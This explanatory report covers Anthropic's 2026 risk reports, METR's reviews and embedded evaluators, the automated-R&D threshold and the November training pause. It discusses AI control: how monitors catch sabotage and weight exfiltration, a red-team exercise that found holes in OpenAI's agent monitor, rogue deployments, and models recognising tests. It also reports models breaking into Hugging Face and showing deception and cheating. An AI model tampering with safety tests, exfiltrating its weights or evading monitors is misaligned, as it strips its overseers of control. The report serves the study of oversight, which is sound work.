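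Anthropic built the argument in its February report from numbered claims, and in August it treated the misalignment chapter most formally. Numbering the claims lets a critic reject one and work out which conclusions depend on it. But a long argument can be weaker than it looks. If a conclusion needed ten independent claims, each 95% likely, all ten would be true only about 60% of the time. Safeguards that back each other up strengthen the argument, because only one of them has to work.

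Anthropic distinguishes reversible threats, which people can still put right after discovering what the model did, from irreversible ones, which they can't. If a model tampers with its successor's safety tests, engineers who find out before relying on the results can discard them and run the tests again. But if a model copies its own weights to servers outside the company, finding out the next day doesn't bring the copies back. Tampering can also become irreversible if nobody notices until the successor has helped train later models.

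This distinction affects what a monitor has to do. If it catches half of all attempts, each independently of the others, a model that tampers with tests ten times has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of never being caught, so detection afterwards works well. But a model that tries to copy its weights has to succeed only once, and its first attempt has an even chance of getting past the monitor. The company therefore has to block such an action before it happens or make it impossible.

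Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August an automated monitor checked every agent action on Anthropic's most-used internal platform before the action ran. Another system reviewed agents' activity afterwards and passed a few of the most worrying cases to people. Neither covers agents that run outside the monitored system, as some had earlier in the year.

### METR's October review

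METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept its conclusions.

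The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

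This gives limited support for releasing the next model. If the risk is low because models can't yet do much damage, Anthropic has to show that again each time it builds a more capable one. A low rating is also weak evidence if the same methods might have given a low rating when the risk was high.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In its other project, METR studied how quickly the models' capabilities were growing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the project ran inside Anthropic between August 12 and October 29 and took up the time of roughly two and a half full-time METR employees. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that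 METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the METR team was not unanimous. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is easy to tell whether a model has succeeded.

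Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

| Estimate | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Index scores for Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
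| The same scores under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores when METR included other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it understates the total. METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

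METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The effect on the company's progress could also be much smaller, because researchers still have to wait for training runs and many experiments lead nowhere.

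The team also found no bottleneck that seemed likely to prevent progress over the next year. It was cautious about this conclusion because its view of several bottlenecks had changed as it learned more.

### A threshold at two, and an estimate of 1.97

One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is to double the fastest rate of progress sustained without much help from AI, and METR's findings come close to that. The main doubt is that the baseline, Anthropic's progress before late 2025, may have been unusually slow, and a slow rate is easier to double than the fastest one.

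In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, its private report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

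METR's measurements are not precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the answer depends on how the company treats doubt. In 2025 Anthropic treated Opus 4 as over its threshold because it was unsure, but in August 2026 its public wording put the result under the threshold despite the doubt.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed it, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic has since found that it met the threshold.

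The threshold is meant as an early warning, so the risk could be low even if the models had crossed it. The date of the crossing still matters because, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development by then. A company that recognizes the crossing months late may also be late with those protections. METR's finding also makes its October agreement less reassuring, because that agreement was based mainly on the limits on what the models could do, and those limits were receding about twice as fast as before.

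### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore learn that METR saw no serious bottleneck, but cannot examine the analysis behind that judgment. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

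Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying that the information was commercially sensitive and that publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If other developers sped up, the risks that worry METR would get worse.

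This is a reasonable argument for keeping research methods secret, since nobody can withdraw a method once competitors have read it. It is less convincing for overall measurements and forecasts, which might show how fast Anthropic is progressing without revealing its methods. Anthropic also had commercial reasons for secrecy as it prepared to sell shares to the public. A second reviewer with the same access could check METR's judgment without publishing the sensitive material.

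Midway through the project, Anthropic also cancelled METR's planned check of how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion. Mint reports that Anthropic has published its own figure, which puts safety work at about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development in a sample week in July. METR did not verify the company's allocation.

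### The checks in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if it has heavily redacted the report and the report covers a model over the threshold for automated AI research. In August it held that none of its models had crossed that threshold, but METR believes the July models may have. If they did, Anthropic's own judgment may have exempted it from a review it should have had to obtain. METR reviewed two chapters anyway.

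The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for an outside review, but thezvi reports that it had not done so when the August report came out. When the policy appeared, thezvi noted that Anthropic otherwise promised only to "work towards" seeking comprehensive public reviews.

The policy also provides for a review, roughly once a year, of whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures. Such a review could establish that staff ran the required tests on time or that the board received a required report, but not whether the tests were any good. It might have caught the eleven-month gap in the biological-weapons classifiers if the reviewers had checked where the classifiers were running.

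Employees can also report suspected violations of the policy. They are more likely than a visiting reviewer to know where to look, but they may worry about their jobs. Under the 2025 version of the policy, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or could go to the board if they concerned that officer's own conduct.

METR has published its reviews, and SecureBio has published a pilot review of the February report. Anthropic does not appear to have published a procedural review or an account of what employees have reported. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether either check has found a problem.

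### Evaluators with employee-level access

On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. In an essay the month before, Dario Amodei had proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The six still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

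The embedded team can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can object to them publicly without revealing what they cover. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* also describes two lower levels of access.

| Level | What the evaluator may see | What it may publish | Named evaluator |
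|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Information for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| Middle | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions it can challenge | None announced |
| Highest | Roughly what an employee in risk assessment sees | Much the same as the middle level | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the weapons chapter of the August report. Anthropic was also working on an arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into in July.

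McCandlish said the November assessment was separate from this arrangement and had begun well before it. Under that assessment's terms, Anthropic had the right to redact unilaterally anything not already public, so the newer terms are clearly better for readers. How much better depends on what Anthropic asks to redact. Growth rates and forecasts don't obviously belong in any of the protected categories, but a broad reading of "model architecture" might cover much of what explains faster progress.

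Reviewers' independence is harder to secure by contract. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent of it, for example by owning none of its shares and taking none of its funding. METR took no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. By August, METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it still needs the company's cooperation and acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own reviewers.

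People also move between the reviewers and the companies. METR disclosed that one member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objected that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Krell said that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and have decades of practice behind them, and thought METR's staff would spend most of their time just keeping up. In August Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents running at any one time on one internal platform, or about 5,000 for each of the six METR employees.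 The comparison is also generous because bank examiners answer to a regulator with legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

### Outside review at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement. Reuters reported in the week of Anthropic's announcement that OpenAI, like Anthropic, had first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

OpenAI has already given outsiders access for narrower work. A METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found new vulnerabilities, which METR announced on October 22. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified the repairs, according to Bot Mutiny. METR ran a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March and also found several weaknesses.

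An exercise of this kind can prove that a safeguard has a hole, which a reviewer usually can't do from a written report, but it doesn't estimate the overall risk. OpenAI doesn't regularly publish a document like Anthropic's Risk Report for METR to review, though METR did evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

There is much less public evidence of outside review at Google. The company took part in a METR pilot with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the danger of rogue deployments, in which AI agents run inside a company without its permission or control. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR's list of publications includes several reviews devoted to Anthropic or OpenAI, but none devoted to Google. However, Google has signed a White House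 agreement on independent evaluation, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

### Reviewing a model without the power to stop it

A reviewer with inside access can check whether a company's public statements match its private ones. METR did this with the "factor of 2", which readers of the public report could not have questioned in the same way. Such a reviewer can also get a company to correct its reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research chapter of the February Risk Report and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR later published its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the company had discussed with the reviewers.

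Establishing that a model is safe is much harder for a reviewer. METR could agree with Anthropic's low ratings, but it could not confidently rule out misalignment from the evidence in the report. If a company's own tests can't detect the danger, giving an outsider the results doesn't solve the problem. The reviewer would need to run better tests, but the November team did not try the unreleased models.

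Reviews also take time. METR published its verdict on the July 15 models on November 5, sixteen weeks later. Meanwhile, Anthropic finished training two more internal models, the first in August or September and the second in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Embedded reviewers should be able to work faster because they don't have to wait for a report before starting.

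A late finding about a reversible threat can still be useful, because the company can fix the fault and retest the model. If the threat is irreversible, a reviewer would have to find the problem before the company relied on the model, and somebody would have to act on the finding. METR can publish a warning but cannot delay a release or a training run. Unless Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, its management could disagree with a worrying review and continue without explicit approval from the board or the trust.

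## A threshold is met, and training and releases are paused, autumn 2026

On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model and paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic's written policy doesn't link these decisions to the threshold, and the company had apparently decided to delay training before it declared the threshold met.

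### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

Anthropic would meet the threshold if its models could replace its whole research staff, or if the pace of AI progress doubled. In the policy's example, doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in a year instead of a nine-fold one.

Progress that fast is hard to measure in time to act on it. A gain of 81-fold a year is threefold every three months, so a company working from three-month-old data would miss a threefold gain. The policy therefore allows Anthropic to act if it observes or expects the doubling. The baseline for the comparison must span at least three generations of models.

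*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the filing. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it admitted that this had already happened to it, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), it based that forecast on internal estimates and on the models it expected to build, not those it had. On November 10, it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", again judging by future models and its overall rate of progress. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

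One day earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2. It wrote in the system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. Zinner points out that this is compatible with the filing, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is going.

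thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, doesn't accept the card's conclusion. METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and thezvi argues that nobody could read that estimate and confidently rule out a doubling. METR's figure referred to a newer internal model, but thezvi considers the two models close in ability. The objection is fair as far as confidence goes. It doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold, and Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed it by mid-July.

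Outsiders can't check the November determination. Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind, or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Its forecasts were also among the material it had kept METR from publishing. Still, relying on expected acceleration was the more cautious choice. In August, with an estimate just under two, the company had publicly said it was below the threshold.

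### What the policy then required

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. According to Williams and Freund, its commitment at this stage was to pursue the relevant goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which are nonbinding. In the November 10 filing, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

The firmest requirement attached to the threshold is outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report. This requirement applies only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had made its determination without saying that any existing model had done so.

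The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last one. In that report, Anthropic must discuss whether it believes it has crossed any thresholds. The company may already be training the next model by then.

The policy's promise to delay when Anthropic is "in the lead" probably did not apply either. The November determination may well mean that the company was about to develop a highly capable model, which would meet the first condition. But the promise also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

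Anthropic almost certainly lacked clear evidence that nobody would soon catch up. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that his company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic did tell investors that its use of AI was strengthening its "leadership position", but being ahead is much weaker evidence than the kind it needed.

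The policy's other promise to delay applies only if every close competitor is well protected, and Anthropic had not publicly claimed to have evidence of that. So the written policy left the company free to continue, and the November measures are best understood as Anthropic using its discretion to pause in other cases.

The dates support this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* found that Anthropic had disclosed in its October 26 filing that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". This appears to be the delay Amodei announced in November. If so, the company decided on it at least two weeks before declaring the threshold met.

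### The three limits of November 30

Amodei announced the measures in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as first steps that Anthropic hoped "to formalize over time". The measures differ in what they cover and how they end.

| Measure | What it covers | What it leaves alone | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next frontier model, moved from November to January | Smaller-scale research | In January, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress |
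| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Models already on sale | When Anthropic is better at detecting misuse, with no date given |
| Waiting period | Use of each new model that "advances the frontier" in research to make later models more capable | Alignment, security and other safety work | 14 days after training |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a very large body of data. Anthropic postponed it mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). OpenAI's summer pause, by contrast, followed a break-in by its own models.

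This is a good point to wait if the aim is to avoid harm that can't be undone, because nobody can steal the weights of a model that doesn't exist yet, and such a model can't sabotage its successors. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic was using the time to work on safety and security. It had moved dozens of engineers to this work from improving the models' abilities, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It was also training sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, had dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, and was replacing outside software components with its own.

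Amodei acknowledged in a note to the essay that smaller experiments were continuing during the delay and would make up for some of the lost time, though by no means all of it.

Reports differ on the scope of the release pause. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Tech Trenches described a hold on "some newer models" until the classifiers that detect misuse improve. Both describe a pause in general release, which doesn't obviously rule out giving a model to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. The pause also doesn't stop the company's own staff from using a model. It therefore guards against misuse by the public but does little about the danger that the automated-research threshold is meant to address, which arises inside the company.

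The 14-day wait does address that danger, and Amodei called it an experiment. As described, it restricts only the new model, so researchers can presumably keep using the previous one. If the new model would make research a fifth faster, the company would lose a little over two days of progress by waiting two weeks to use it. The wait barely slows development, but it gives staff two weeks to study a model before they use it to help build the next one. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly they can find a hidden fault, and Anthropic has acknowledged that its models may recognize when they are being tested.

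### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei had set out his reasons that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. He thought that in 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that was more capable but no better aligned might take over many of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

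Amodei considered a pause pointless in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous one might behave. Current models show deception, cheating and hacking, so researchers can now learn from studying them. This matters to the economists' argument about irreversible choices, in which waiting is worthwhile only if the delay produces information. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

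Under Amodei's three-step plan, AI companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement that included China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, published before the November essay, thezvi concluded from the filing that the company would not slow down on its own. The November 30 measures went further than that reading suggested, although Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

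In the second essay he proposed a US law with five elements:

- Companies would assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed independent bodies would test models, and a regulator could forbid the release of one that was too dangerous.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
- A newly trained model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
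- The law would pace progress at the frontier more generally.

The proposed wait is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic adopted for itself. Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

### What governments and rivals were doing

By then the first step of Amodei's plan had some official support. Amodei wrote that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated similar measures across the industry. On November 9, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and seven other companies joined six countries in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but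 set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

Hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligent AI could become, UA.News reports. Amodei's waiting period instead restricts how fast AI becomes more capable. A limit on ability could prevent some dangers that slower progress would only postpone. But it needs an agreed way to measure how far a system exceeds human intelligence, and a flexible limit is easy to raise.

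Google kept releasing models, and Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 frontier models released between mid-October and November 18. If Google doesn't slow down, Anthropic's delay mostly reduces the risk from Anthropic's own models and shrinks whatever lead Anthropic has. A six-week delay is nearly half of a three-month lead, which is why Amodei called it "very substantial".

### What selling shares to the public changes

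Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after an offering that raised about $81 billion. Going public made the company disclose some things sooner. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so a company has good reason to mention a serious danger even if it isn't sure of it. Investors could read about the threshold in November, while the policy might not have required Anthropic to report it until February. They could also read about the training delay five weeks before Amodei's essay.

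These disclosures were easy to miss. Zinner found no separate announcement of the threshold in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Legal caution may also have influenced the wording, since it is safer in court for a company to warn of a risk too early than too late.

The filing also shows the commercial pressure. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reviewed a draft in which Anthropic devoted about 80 of 261 pages to risks. The company wrote that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. It also said the returns on its safety spending were unclear.

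Anthropic also presented the process behind its threshold as a selling point. It told investors in a filing that each version of Claude helps build the next, "continuously accelerating our pace of development", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The same filing described AI-assisted development as a considerable safety risk, but one Anthropic believed its safety work could manage. thezvi puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. A company with such large commitments can afford a six-week delay much more easily than an open-ended one.

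The founders warned investors in a letter that safe development might require slowing the growth of AI's abilities, especially when AI itself was speeding up that growth, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*.

Outside shareholders who dislike a pause can sell their shares, but they have little power to vote it down. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes how the company divides control:

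| Who | Power |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| The seven co-founders, through a jointly held company | 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors |
| Employees, apart from the co-founders | A vote on certain limited matters |
| Holders of ordinary public shares | One vote per share, within the remaining 49.9% |

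Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly and the interests of people its conduct affects. They can therefore defend a costly delay more easily than directors of an ordinary company can.

Anthropic can still weaken its own policy. Management proposes changes and the board approves them. The trust cannot veto an amendment, although it can replace most of the directors who vote on it. Amodei, as chief executive, a director and a co-founder, takes part in nearly every stage. thezvi adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The structure protects the policy much better from impatient investors than from founders who change their minds.

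Infobae reports that Anthropic said in November it was studying an update to the policy to keep people in charge of developing its frontier models. The company did not expect to be able to let Claude safely design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, even if that became technically possible. An update could make the 14-day wait a written rule, but the same board could later remove it.

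### Too small, or self-serving?

In a later post on the second essay, thezvi supports most of Amodei's proposals but considers the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei believes it can, or of how he would find out that he was wrong. thezvi also says the evaluators inside AI companies have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

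Amodei's own argument supports the complaint that the six-week delay was too short, since he had said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The delay also looks short compared with Anthropic's delay of Mythos earlier in 2026. In an October post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei said that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

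Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had made a related criticism of the industry's earlier slowdowns. He called them a good first step, but told Fortune (2026) that the frontier needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. He also wanted companies to use the extra time to build serious preventive controls, which he thought were still missing. Anthropic's announcement partly meets his first demand, because it gives a start date for training and a wait of a fixed number of days. But it doesn't specify what level of security or alignment would be good enough in January, or how well the company must detect misuse before it resumes general releases.

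Tech Trenches questions the motives as well as the size. It notes that the products that bring in revenue arrived on time. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the September essay, and Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, came out ten days before the shares began trading. Anthropic had described the training delay to investors as a risk, then presented it to the public as leadership. The shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, though Tech Trenches concedes that index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

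The timing doesn't show that the delay was fake. Tech Trenches itself believes Anthropic moved the date, because a false prospectus would carry legal risk. Its more serious objection is that the public never saw the original schedule and can't see when training starts. METR's six embedded employees might be able to check both and report what they find. The 14-day wait would be harder to check, since Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and much of it could also make models more capable.

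Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, attacked the proposed law. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, he argues that Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to restrain the officials who would have power over it. He also expects rules for frontier developers to favor companies that can afford many lawyers and to keep newcomers out.

The second danger depends on how lawmakers write the rule. A waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own does, would delay the leaders but not the companies catching up to them. A waiting period for every large model could protect the leaders' position. His worry about officials is harder to answer, because an agency that can extend a wait could do so for political reasons or under pressure from a competitor. But leaving the decision to the companies has the weakness that Tech Trenches describes,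 and Amodei concedes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".
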